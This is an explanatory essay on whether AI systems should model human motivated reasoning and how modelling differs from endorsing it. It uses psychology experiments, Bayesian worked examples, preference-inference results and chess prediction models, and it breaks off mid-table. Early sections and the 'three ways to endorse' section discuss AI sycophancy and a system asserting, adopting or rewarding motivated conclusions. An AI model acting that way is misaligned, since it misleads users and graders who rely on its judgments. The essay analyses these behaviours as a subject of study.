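# Whether AI systems should model human motivated reasoning, and how modelling it differs from endorsing it

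## What motivated reasoning is, and what it means to model or endorse it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) notes that Francis Bacon described it in 1620. Psychologists have since found it in how people think about capital punishment, gun control, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. It can also occur when the stakes are low and no one else is present. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on an online forum, describes someone who has been playing a computer game all evening and knows at ten o'clock that it is time for bed. The player thinks that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that going to bed half an hour late is not that bad. Either thought might be reasonable on its own, but the player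 came up with them because they allow another turn.

Motivated reasoning matters for AI because chatbots and similar systems learn from text that people wrote, some of it to defend what they already wanted to believe, and often also from people's ratings of the systems' answers. These systems also advise people who reason this way. A system that has picked up the habit may reproduce it in its answers, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user or rater wants to hear. A developer might try to prevent this by training a system only on correct standards of reasoning, but a system that expects everyone to weigh evidence fairly will sometimes be wrong about what people will conclude. Whether a system can understand motivated reasoning without engaging in it depends partly on what "modelling", "endorsing" and "correct standards" mean, and defining those terms requires describing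 the psychology first.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most later work starts from Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda, a social psychologist, defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the true answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both work by influencing which beliefs, memories and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal choose the ones they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal choose the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) call all reasoning motivated, since everyone reasons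 with some goal. The term usually covers only reasoning in which a directional goal dominates.

Experimenters create an accuracy goal by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making either answer more attractive. For example, they may tell people that they will have to justify their verdict to others. In one simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, people who expected to do this relied less on the evidence they had seen first. This happened only if they were told before they saw the evidence, which suggests that the goal changed how they took in the evidence, not only how cautious they were at the end.

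Wanting to be right doesn't help someone who lacks a better method. In another experiment, people who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant details sway their predictions more than other people did, apparently because they thought harder about all the information they had. Kunda also suspected that a strong wish to be right could increase bias in someone who also wants a particular answer, since the extra effort may go into building better justifications for it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. Hutmacher and colleagues cite later experiments in which incentives for accuracy reduced motivated reasoning, at least somewhat.

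On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can. They keep what she calls, borrowing the phrase from earlier authors, an "illusion of objectivity". They apply real rules and cite real evidence, but do not notice that they would have thought of other rules and evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion.

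An experiment by Kunda and William Klein illustrates both the bias and its limit. People saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to have him as a partner in a trivia game, others as an opponent. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did, but still above average. They also thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which would make a perfect score less impressive. This helps predict how a motivated reasoner will judge evidence, because the person's wish sets the direction of the bias and the facts they cannot explain away limit its size.

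### Where the wish enters the reasoning

A wish can affect how people look for evidence, how they judge and recall it, and when they decide they have seen enough. Research supports some of these effects better than others.

To study how people search for information, Taber and Lodge gave students sixteen hidden arguments about affirmative action or gun control on a screen and let them open eight. Each argument carried the name of an organisation whose position the students knew. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed so that they could later explain the issue to other students, but they tended to choose arguments from their own side. Hutmacher and colleagues report that, across many studies, people prefer information that agrees with their views, but the size of the preference varies a great deal. Some people read the other side to learn what it thinks or to explain it away, so reading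 both sides does not prove that someone is even-handed.

Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence is the step with the clearest support. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study that went against their view, and they gave respectable reasons, such as small samples or missing controls. The three psychologists suggested that people take agreeable arguments at face value and examine disagreeable ones closely, an explanation that Edwards (1996) later took up. In a follow-up that Kunda reports, telling people to be objective had no effect on the bias, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if its results had been the opposite removed it.

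This scrutiny has limits, as the trivia players' ratings did. Kunda and B. R. Sherman had people read about a study in which caffeine either promoted or hindered the progress of a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers who read that it promoted the disease, and light consumers who read the opposite, listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound. But they could still tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones. Researchers disagree about what changes when a finding is unwelcome. Some think people pick different arguments and statistical rules for welcome and unwelcome findings, and others think people simply think harder about the unwelcome ones. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that both may be true.

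Selective memory has weaker support. In experiments by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. A 1999 meta-analysis found that people remember agreeable information better than disagreeable information, but the effect was small and varied widely between studies, perhaps because people who want to rebut an unwelcome fact have to remember it.

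The last step is deciding to stop searching. In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Decision Science News describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second, and the experimenters could time how long each kept looking. Psychologists cite the work as evidence that people cut a search short when the answer so far is the one they hoped for.

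How much of all this comes from wishes, and how much from what people already believed, is still in dispute.

### Four reports and one wish

A small calculation illustrates the effect of unequal scrutiny. Suppose a coffee drinker wants to know whether coffee is harmless, and hopes that it is. She starts undecided and reads four reports, two supporting the claim that coffee is harmless and two against it.

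The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 to 75%. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 means the report is three times as probable if coffee is harmless as if it is not. A ratio of 1/3 is equally strong evidence against the claim. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged because the report is equally probable either way (Crupi, 2009).

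Bayes' rule, the normative standard here (a rule for how one ought to reason), tells her to multiply her starting odds by the ratio of each report, provided that the reports are independent of one another. Let the two favourable reports have a ratio of 3 each and the two unfavourable ones 1/3 each:

1 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1

She should end where she began, at even odds. Now suppose that she gives the unwelcome reports half their weight. In the mathematics, weight is an exponent on the ratio. An exponent of 1 leaves a report at full strength, and an exponent of 0 turns its ratio into 1, so that she ignores it. An exponent of 0.5 turns 1/3 into about 0.58:

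1 × 3 × 3 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 3

Her odds are now 3 to 1, so she is 75% confident that coffee is harmless. She has read all four reports and counted the unwelcome ones against her view, but not by enough. The weight of one half is illustrative rather than measured. A discount is motivated when it depends on a report's conclusion rather than its quality. If the two unfavourable reports really were worse studies, giving them less weight would be justified, and their ratios would be closer to 1 to begin with.

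A second reader, who dislikes coffee and halves the favourable reports instead, ends at 1 to 3, or 25%. The two readers started in agreement and read the same pages, but ended fifty percentage points apart. Taber and Lodge found that people's attitudes grew more extreme after they read arguments on both sides, especially among those with the strongest views and the most political knowledge. They also acknowledge that many earlier attempts to show this by measuring attitudes directly before and after had failed.

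The coffee drinker could also reach 3 to 1, or 75%, by weighing the reports fairly but forgetting one of the unfavourable ones, since 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3. Her stated confidence therefore doesn't reveal how she reached it. A fifth report, unfavourable with a ratio of 1/3, would lower her confidence to 50% if she had forgotten an earlier report but remembered this one. If she instead halves the weight of unfavourable evidence, her confidence would fall only to about 63%. Reminding her of the earlier unfavourable report would help if she had forgotten it, but not if she had discounted it.

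### Recognising, predicting and simulating

In the example, the coffee drinker should believe the odds are even, but she believes they are three to one. The first answer comes from a normative standard, while predicting the second requires a descriptive model, an account of how people in fact reason, right or wrong. Stanovich (1999) describes a long dispute over what such gaps mean. Some researchers see systematic irrationality in them. Others reply that the experimenter chose the wrong standard, or that the people in the experiment were sensibly answering a different question from the one intended. A forecaster predicting the coffee drinker's belief doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the correct prediction is 75% either way.

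Modelling motivated reasoning involves three abilities. *Recognising* it means seeing, from what the coffee drinker read and wrote, that what she discounts depends on what she wishes were true. *Predicting* it means forecasting what she will conclude. *Simulating* it means producing the reasoning in her voice, raising the objections to sample size that she would raise and omitting those she would pass over. A system may have one ability without the others. It could forecast 75% from a formula but be unable to write a sentence that sounds like her, or it could write a convincing monologue but miss the same pattern in a real letter.

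Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten language models the materials from four political experiments, which had 8,558 human participants in all. In one experiment, about an energy law, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion did not. The models received the same cues but no character to play, so the study did not test whether they could reason as a partisan would when asked to play one. Across the four experiments, no model's pattern of answers correlated strongly with the human one. The highest correlation in any single experiment was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of results come in the same order, and most were far lower or not significant. Several comparisons were excluded because the models declined to answer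 too often.

This is evidence about whether a motivational cue makes a model answer as people do, but not about whether the same model, if asked, could predict what a party loyalist would say. A person with no stake in a quarrel may predict both sides of it very well. The ten models were also mostly small, and by late 2026 they were well behind the strongest systems. For the other abilities, Pate and colleagues point to separate work where models assigned a political or personal identity did show something like motivated reasoning, and where models had some difficulty identifying human motivated reasoning in text.

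### Three ways to endorse it

A system can have all three abilities without endorsing motivated reasoning. It endorses the reasoning when it does one of three further things. It may *assert* the conclusion as true, such as by telling the coffee drinker that coffee is 75% likely to be harmless when the four reports support only even odds. It may *adopt the method*, such as by halving the weight of evidence against an answer it has reason to favour. Or it may *reward* the reasoning in others, such as by praising the coffee drinker's analysis as balanced or giving it a high mark when serving as a grader.

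A system can show one of these forms without the others. A system that uses motivated reasoning may assert nothing false if the conclusion it favours happens to be true. A grader may reward a slanted essay while its own answers on the subject stay accurate. Using motivated reasoning is probably the hardest form to notice, because it shows up only over many cases, as a pattern in what evidence the system doubts.

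Simulation is the form of modelling closest to endorsement. A monologue that a system writes for the coffee drinker may match, word for word, one that it would write if it shared her view. The two differ in attribution, because in a simulation it is stated or plainly understood that the belief is hers. "She thinks the unfavourable studies were too small" is a claim about her, and it may be true even if the studies were large.

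### What "only correct standards" could mean

The proposal to train a system only on correct epistemic standards (rules for forming beliefs) can be read in at least three ways, and whether such a system could understand a motivated reasoner depends on which reading is meant.

On the first reading, the developer trains the system only on true statements. These can still include statements about motivated reasoning, such as "People find more fault with studies that go against them" and accurate reports of the experiments in Kunda's review. A system trained on such text could learn how people reason badly, and use that knowledge to recognise and predict motivated reasoning. It might even see examples of such reasoning, since an accurate transcript of a bad argument is a true record of what someone said. Whether it learned to simulate the coffee drinker would depend on how many such records the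 developer included.

A stricter developer might remove every example of bad reasoning, including accurate records of how people reason. This would exclude the transcripts, most political speeches and many letters to newspapers. It would also exclude much of the psychology, which uses such examples to explain its findings. Kunda's article, for instance, describes a reader who hopes a study's methods are poor so as not to have to believe it. The filter would also miss some falsehoods, since people can reason well from false premises. A system trained on the remaining text would learn Bayes' rule but would have little evidence that the coffee drinker departs from it, or by how much. If asked for her conclusion, it would probably answer 50%. It might infer from other knowledge that people judge poorly when they want a particular answer, but it couldn't derive the size of her discount from the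 rules of correct reasoning, because that is a fact about people.

The third reading concerns what developers reward and leaves the training text unchanged. Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, on a very large body of writing. They then turn it into an assistant in post-training, often with the help of human ratings. (Pate and colleagues use "base LLM" differently, to mean a finished assistant that has no character to play.) A developer could leave the first stage as it is and reward only correct reasoning in the second. The base model would already have been trained to predict the words of many people talking themselves into things, so ignorance of motivated reasoning would no longer be the main worry.

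The result then depends on what the graders count as "correct" when the question is about a person. If they check the forecast against what the coffee drinker went on to say, they reward the model for answering 75%. If they mark every departure from Bayes' rule as a mistake, even when the model is describing someone else's reasoning, they teach it to answer 50%, which is an inaccurate forecast of what she says.

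## How motivated reasoning is told apart from honest disagreement

The coffee drinker who read two favourable and two unfavourable reports ended at 75% because she gave the unfavourable ones half their weight. Someone who hears only her answer cannot know that, because another reader might reach 75% from the same four reports without caring whether coffee is harmless. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) explain that this makes motivated reasoning hard to demonstrate, because a researcher who wants to show that people changed their minds too little needs some idea of how much they should have changed them. They add that it may be rational to disregard information that is far from what one already believed, since such information can seem less plausible.

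### Four readers who end at 75%

Suppose that one institute published both unfavourable reports, and compare the coffee drinker with three readers who have no stake in the answer.

The confident reader has read about coffee before and starts at odds of 3 to 1 that it is harmless. She gives every report its full weight, so her final odds are 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

The reader who distrusts the institute starts at even odds. She thinks the institute does careless work, so she halves the weight of its reports, whatever their conclusions. This is the same calculation the coffee drinker makes, and she also ends at 75%.

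The reader who distrusts the field also starts at even odds, but she thinks coffee researchers tend to report harm whether or not there is any. She therefore treats an unfavourable report as weak evidence and a favourable one as strong evidence, wherever it comes from, and she also ends at 75%.

A fifth report would separate some of these readers. The last two columns of the table show where each reader would end up if that report were an unfavourable one from a different institute, or a favourable one from the institute that published the unfavourable pair.

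| Reader | Before reading | After four reports | Fifth report unfavourable, different institute | Fifth report favourable, same institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinker | 50% | 75% | 63% | 90% |
| Confident reader | 75% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| Distrusts the institute | 50% | 75% | 50% | 84% |
| Distrusts the field | 50% | 75% | 63% | 90% |

Asking people what they thought beforehand identifies the confident reader, if she remembers and answers honestly. The favourable report identifies the reader who distrusts the institute, because she discounts its work even when the news is good. But the coffee drinker and the reader who distrusts the field have the same entries in every column. More reports on coffee would not separate them, since both give every unfavourable report half weight and every favourable one full weight.

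The reader who distrusts coffee research may be wrong to do so, but her conclusion follows from her distrust by Bayes' rule. An ordinary reader might expect 75% of reports to be favourable if coffee is harmless and 25% if it is not, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3. The distrustful reader expects 52% and 17%. For her, a favourable report still has a ratio of about 3 (52/17), but an unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.58 (48/83), which makes it weaker evidence of harm than it is for the ordinary reader.

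### Why responses to evidence may not reveal a motive

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, so those observations cannot favour one over the other. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows this for a model of people who want accurate beliefs but also want particular conclusions. In that model, anyone whose wishes affect her beliefs has what Little calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such wishes who would hold the same beliefs as her whatever information they both saw. The reader who distrusts the field is the coffee drinker's equivalent in this sense.

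Researchers therefore cannot detect motivated reasoning by comparing how people of different parties, or with different starting beliefs, respond to the same information. Following people through a series of reports doesn't help either. According to Little, a pattern of beliefs that fits Bayes' rule doesn't show that motives were absent, because a motivated person's beliefs can fit it too.

Some of the classic evidence for motivated reasoning could also reflect honest disagreement. In one experiment, death penalty supporters found more fault with a study that went against their view than with one that supported it, but they may have sincerely thought that a study contradicting much else they believed was probably flawed. A follow-up experiment is harder to explain this way. The bias disappeared when people asked themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite,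 even though an honest reason to doubt surprising results would still have applied.

Little's result concerns what people believe after they receive information. Researchers could still distinguish motivated reasoning from honest disagreement with experiments that change the motive itself, or that remove anything a person without a motive could learn from.

### Identity-protective cognition

In the legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in groups they value. They can have this motive without any particular wish about the subject in question. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but if her friends and colleagues reject that opinion, they may trust her less. She can therefore have a strong motive to agree with them.

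In terms of the coffee calculation, Kahan's theory is that a person's group allegiance changes the likelihood ratio she assigns to a new report, while under ordinary confirmation bias her existing belief changes it. The two usually look alike because committed partisans tend to believe already what their party holds. On new issues, where people have no real opinion yet, Kahan's theory predicts that opposing groups will still read the same information differently. Confirmation bias does not predict this, because there is no existing belief to confirm. Even such a split would not prove a motive, because members of the two groups may trust different experts, or hold different general views about industry and government that honestly bear on the new issue.

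A person's education or intelligence is a poor guide to whether her disagreement is motivated. Some researchers have suggested that better reasoners would be more biased about politics because they are better at defending their side. *Bayesian or biased?* tested this by comparing people's beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and measuring their reasoning with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. It found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias, and people who scored higher on the quiz ended closer to the benchmark. In *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news overall, including news that contradicted their positions, but on some topics their judgements were more motivated.

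### Experiments that isolate the motive

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 people in the United States answered numerical questions on nine politically charged topics, including crime, refugees, income mobility and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be above or below the true answer. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came at random from one of two sources, one always accurate and the other always inaccurate, and participants judged how likely it was that theirs came from the accurate one.

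Suppose the message is that the answer is higher. The accurate source sends that message if the answer is higher, and the inaccurate source sends it if the answer is lower. By the participant's own account, each has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message should not change her opinion of the source. Her earlier beliefs cannot explain a change, because the number she gave already reflects them. A participant who thinks that refugees greatly increased violent crime will have given a high number, so she has no more reason to believe "higher" than "lower".

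Participants nevertheless rated messages that favoured their party's position as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than messages that went against it. The gap was modest, but with a standard error of 0.6 points it was very unlikely to be due to chance. It was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Messages on three neutral topics received ratings in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a plan registered in advance, and the main findings held.

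Thaler describes the effect by adding a term to Bayes' rule. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for someone who reasons as a Bayesian, above 1 when trusting the source suits what the person wants to believe, and below 1 when it doesn't. The experiment fixes the likelihood ratio at 1, so any systematic change must come from the motive factor. If the starting odds were even and the average ratings were 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones, the factor would be about 1.2 for welcome messages and 1/1.2 for unwelcome ones.

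Thaler considered whether participants had misreported the number they thought was in the middle or misunderstood how the inaccurate source worked, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the results. On the political topics, participants trusted false messages that reinforced their existing errors more than true messages that corrected them. The direction of a person's error can therefore be a clue to what she wants to believe, though in a single case the error may also come from bad information.

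People rarely get news about whether their own guess is too high or too low. According to *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), Lilley and Wheaton devised a test that presents information either as fact or as a hypothetical. People have less reason to defend themselves against a hypothetical, and participants changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable.

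Little and Nunnari's experiments used real ballot proposals and varied the order of the information. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, so the order shouldn't change the result. Suppose two people who start with no stake read the four coffee reports, and both learn that they will lose their jobs if coffee proves harmful. One learns this before reading and can discount the reports as she goes, while the other learns it only after weighing them. If the first ends at 75% and the second at 50%, the difference suggests that the motive changed how the first person read the reports.

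In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six proposals, such as a plan for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show an endorsement from either. Participants saw the endorsement before or after a reason for or against the proposal. Many researchers would take two of the results as signs of bias. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their earlier view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other also raised their support by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of seeing a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one. But the endorsement had no greater effect when it came first, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point. The participants may therefore have simply treated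 their party's view as useful information.

The second experiment, also with about 1,500 people, left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour ended about 7 points more supportive than those assigned to argue against. When participants knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 5 points larger. Little and Nunnari found no clear difference in what people remembered, but other measures suggested that those who knew their side before reading paid more attention to information they could use.

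Thaler found a party motive, but Little and Nunnari did not. Thaler used topics on which the parties had well-known positions, while Little and Nunnari needed proposals without such positions and accept that this might explain their result. Both designs measure average effects across many people, so they do not identify which participants were motivated. Little and Nunnari also point out that a motive that affected only a person's starting belief would produce no order effect, and that almost no design could detect it.

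### The same problem when a system infers what people want

AI researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. If someone usually takes one route to work, for example, a system may infer that she prefers it. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic.

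Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts. The *reward* R represents what a person wants, and the *planner* p, which includes all her biases, turns those wants into actions. Applying the planner to the reward gives her *policy* π, which is her behaviour in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see the policy but has to infer the planner and the reward.

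Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose the coffee drinker still has four cups a day after finishing her reading. She may care about her health but underestimate the risk, because she discounts unwelcome reports. She may judge the risk correctly and enjoy coffee enough to accept it. She may have no preferences at all and act from fixed habit. Or she may want to avoid coffee and consistently do the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour is consistent with all four explanations, even the last two, which sound absurd. Each explanation calls for different help. Better evidence might change her mind in the first case, but it would be of little use to her in the second.

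Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. They also show that every pair of a planner p and a reward R has an opposite pair, −p and −R, that produces the same policy. The planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so applying it to −R reverses the sign twice and gives p(R). A person who competently pursues what she wants therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

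More observation doesn't solve this, because in the proof the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A system could therefore predict the coffee drinker's behaviour perfectly and still be unable to determine whether she is biased. In the same way, it could predict motivated reasoning without being able to recognise it.

The usual scientific response would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair of planner and reward. Any such program must be able to reproduce the person's policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The absurd explanations need programs only slightly longer than that. One of them takes the policy, gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that always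 picks the highest immediate reward, so that every act is exactly what the person wanted. The opposite of any pair is about as simple as the original, since it differs only by the changes of sign.

A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, when it operates and how it varies. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first shifts how much people are willing to pay for goods, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, for programming languages that can express these steps briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated because it needs so much detail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not favour the sensible pair either.

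Examining a decision-maker's internal workings may help distinguish motivated reasoning from honest disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who matches a confident opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has a better hand. Her move is the same either way. If she were a computer program, someone reading the code might be able to tell whether she relied on her cards or his behaviour, but only if they knew what each part of the code represented. The same difficulty arises with a brain.

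Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, premises about what people value or what counts as reasonable that behaviour alone cannot supply. Their result concerns preferences in general rather than motivated reasoning, but it bears on the subject because a claim that someone reasons with a motive is a claim about both her wishes and how she reasons.

### Inferring preferences, false beliefs and biases together

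The inference becomes possible with enough such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that starts with many possible people, each with preferences, beliefs about the world, a tendency to make random mistakes and perhaps a tendency to give in to temptation. For each possible person, the model multiplies the probability of the observed actions by how plausible that person was beforehand, then compares the results.

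Temptation arises from hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to heavily favour immediate rewards. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Thirty days later, she will want the $100 instead. Only some people foresee this change and plan around it.

In one of Evans and colleagues' cases, a person walks through a small town three times looking for lunch. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop. A method that allows only random mistakes gives doughnuts as her preference and treats the cafe trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, since she may have planned the detour to avoid temptation. They asked 50 people the same question, and 54% chose the cafe. The margin of error is 7 points, so this result is hardly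 distinguishable from an even split and only weakly supports the model's answer.

False beliefs make the same detour more ambiguous. If the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, the person may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe. In another of their experiments, participants explained such trips in writing, in their own words, and many mentioned a false belief of this kind. The three most likely explanations out of four were the same for the model and the participants.

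The model does not include motivated reasoning. Its imaginary people may start with false beliefs, but they update them by Bayes' rule, and their wishes affect only their actions. To apply the method to the coffee drinker, a developer could add Thaler's motive factor to the list of unknowns. The model could then use the fifth report to rule out the confident reader and the one who distrusts the institute. It could not distinguish the coffee drinker from the reader who distrusts the field, because both explanations make the observed beliefs equally probable. If the developer initially assumed that motive was twice as likely as distrust of the field, the odds would still be two to one at the end.

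Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt, which they call promising, to learn the biases from data instead. The system begins with a planner that is rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone whose mistakes are systematic. It can also learn a planner from supervised examples, where someone already knows what the person wanted. In both cases the developers add an assumption that did not come from the behaviour, either that people are close to rational or that the examples state their wants correctly.

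### What the diagnosis requires

A system can predict the coffee drinker's answer without a standard of correct reasoning, but it needs one to call her reasoning motivated. Thaler's gap of 9 points is evidence of a motive only because Bayes' rule implies a gap of zero. Little and Nunnari's test likewise relies on the rule that order should not affect the final belief. A system that had learned only how people reason could describe the coffee drinker's discount but would have no grounds for calling it a mistake.

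They are still not sufficient, because the system cannot learn from Bayes' rule what the coffee drinker should have believed at the start or how far she should trust coffee researchers. The reader who distrusts the field obeys the rule, so any criticism of her must concern her reasons for distrust. If someone had shown her that journals rarely publish findings of no harm, she would have a good reason. If she adopted the idea only when unfavourable reports began to appear, wishful thinking may have produced it, even though she says she has no stake. It would help to know whether she also doubts unfavourable research on foods she neither likes nor dislikes.

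### Mistaking disagreement for bias

A system that starts at even odds and trusts all four reports will predict that everyone ends at 50%. If it treats any other answer as a sign of bias, it will label all four readers in the table biased, though only the coffee drinker is reasoning from a wish. It would be judging the other three by its own starting point and its own trust in the sources. The confident reader may know of earlier studies that the system has not seen, and calling her biased would then let the system dismiss information it lacks.

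People on opposite sides of an issue accuse each other of motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari give the example of a news story about a crime committed by an immigrant. Supporters of immigration may accuse the media of choosing stories that make immigrants look dangerous, while opponents may accuse the supporters of explaining away the harms of their policy. Each side is confident that it alone is reading the evidence fairly. An AI system whose starting beliefs are closer to one side's would tend to find motivated reasoning on the other side, and it could do so even while applying Bayes' rule correctly.

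An AI system would also be making a mistake if it never diagnosed motivated reasoning. Every reader in the table, including the coffee drinker, has a possible explanation that makes her reasonable, and Little's result means that such an explanation will usually be available. A system that always accepted it would never recognise motivated reasoning.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to think the problem is manageable. People judge each other's wishes and biases every day, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A system that used the same assumptions could make many of the same judgements. For example, most people would dismiss the idea that the coffee drinker hates coffee and always acts against her own wishes, and the system could safely dismiss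 it too.

It is less certain how far people share the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases, so asking them whether they are biased is unreliable. They probably agree on the assumptions most in familiar situations, such as choosing lunch, and least in politics, where they most often accuse each other of motivated reasoning.

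In political cases, then, a system has more reason to compare a person's judgments with each other, such as by asking whether she would accept the same method if it had produced the opposite result. This test still assumes that similar evidence should count equally, but people on both sides of an argument can usually accept that. The test can mislead when she has a real reason to trust one result more than the other, so the system would need to ask for that reason before drawing a conclusion. When the system has only her final answer, it can tell her that the four reports would not bring someone who started at 50% up to 75%, and ask where she started.

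## Whether training on correct reasoning is enough to predict human error

A forecaster who knows Bayes' rule and trusts all four coffee reports will predict that the coffee drinker ends at 50%, but she ends at 75%. Better reasoning alone may not close this gap. A good teacher can often see where a pupil is about to go wrong, but that ability may come from watching many pupils as well as from knowing the subject. Chess allows researchers to separate skill at the game from knowledge of how people play it, and later experiments look for the same difference in language models that predict how people gamble, bargain and change their minds.

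### Chess engines and human moves

Computers have played better chess than any human since about 2005, but people still play millions of games online, on sites that record every move and rate every player. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from one such site, Lichess, to try to predict the move a player of a given rating would make, rather than find the best move. They tested nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is 1525), with about 500,000 positions in each.

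The study first tested two chess engines built to win. Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions using rules devised by human experts. Leela is a neural network that learned from games against itself, so it is close to a system trained only on a correct standard. At most, Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 41% of the time, and Leela 46%. Neither engine was built to predict human moves, and they matched them as often as they did because people often find good moves too.

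Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far ahead it searches, but engines weakened this way did not predict weak players well, because their mistakes were not the ones people make. Every limited version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and the strongest versions were the best predictors for players of almost every level. One middling version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. These results suggest that weak players are not simply strong players who see less far ahead.

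McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a network of Leela's type on human games, 12 million for each rating band, and called the resulting nine models Maia. The models matched 46% to 53% of the human players' moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

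*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The table gives the paper's match rates, using the best-performing version of Leela and of Maia for each group of players.

| Players' rating | Stockfish, deepest search | Leela | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
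| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 48.7% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

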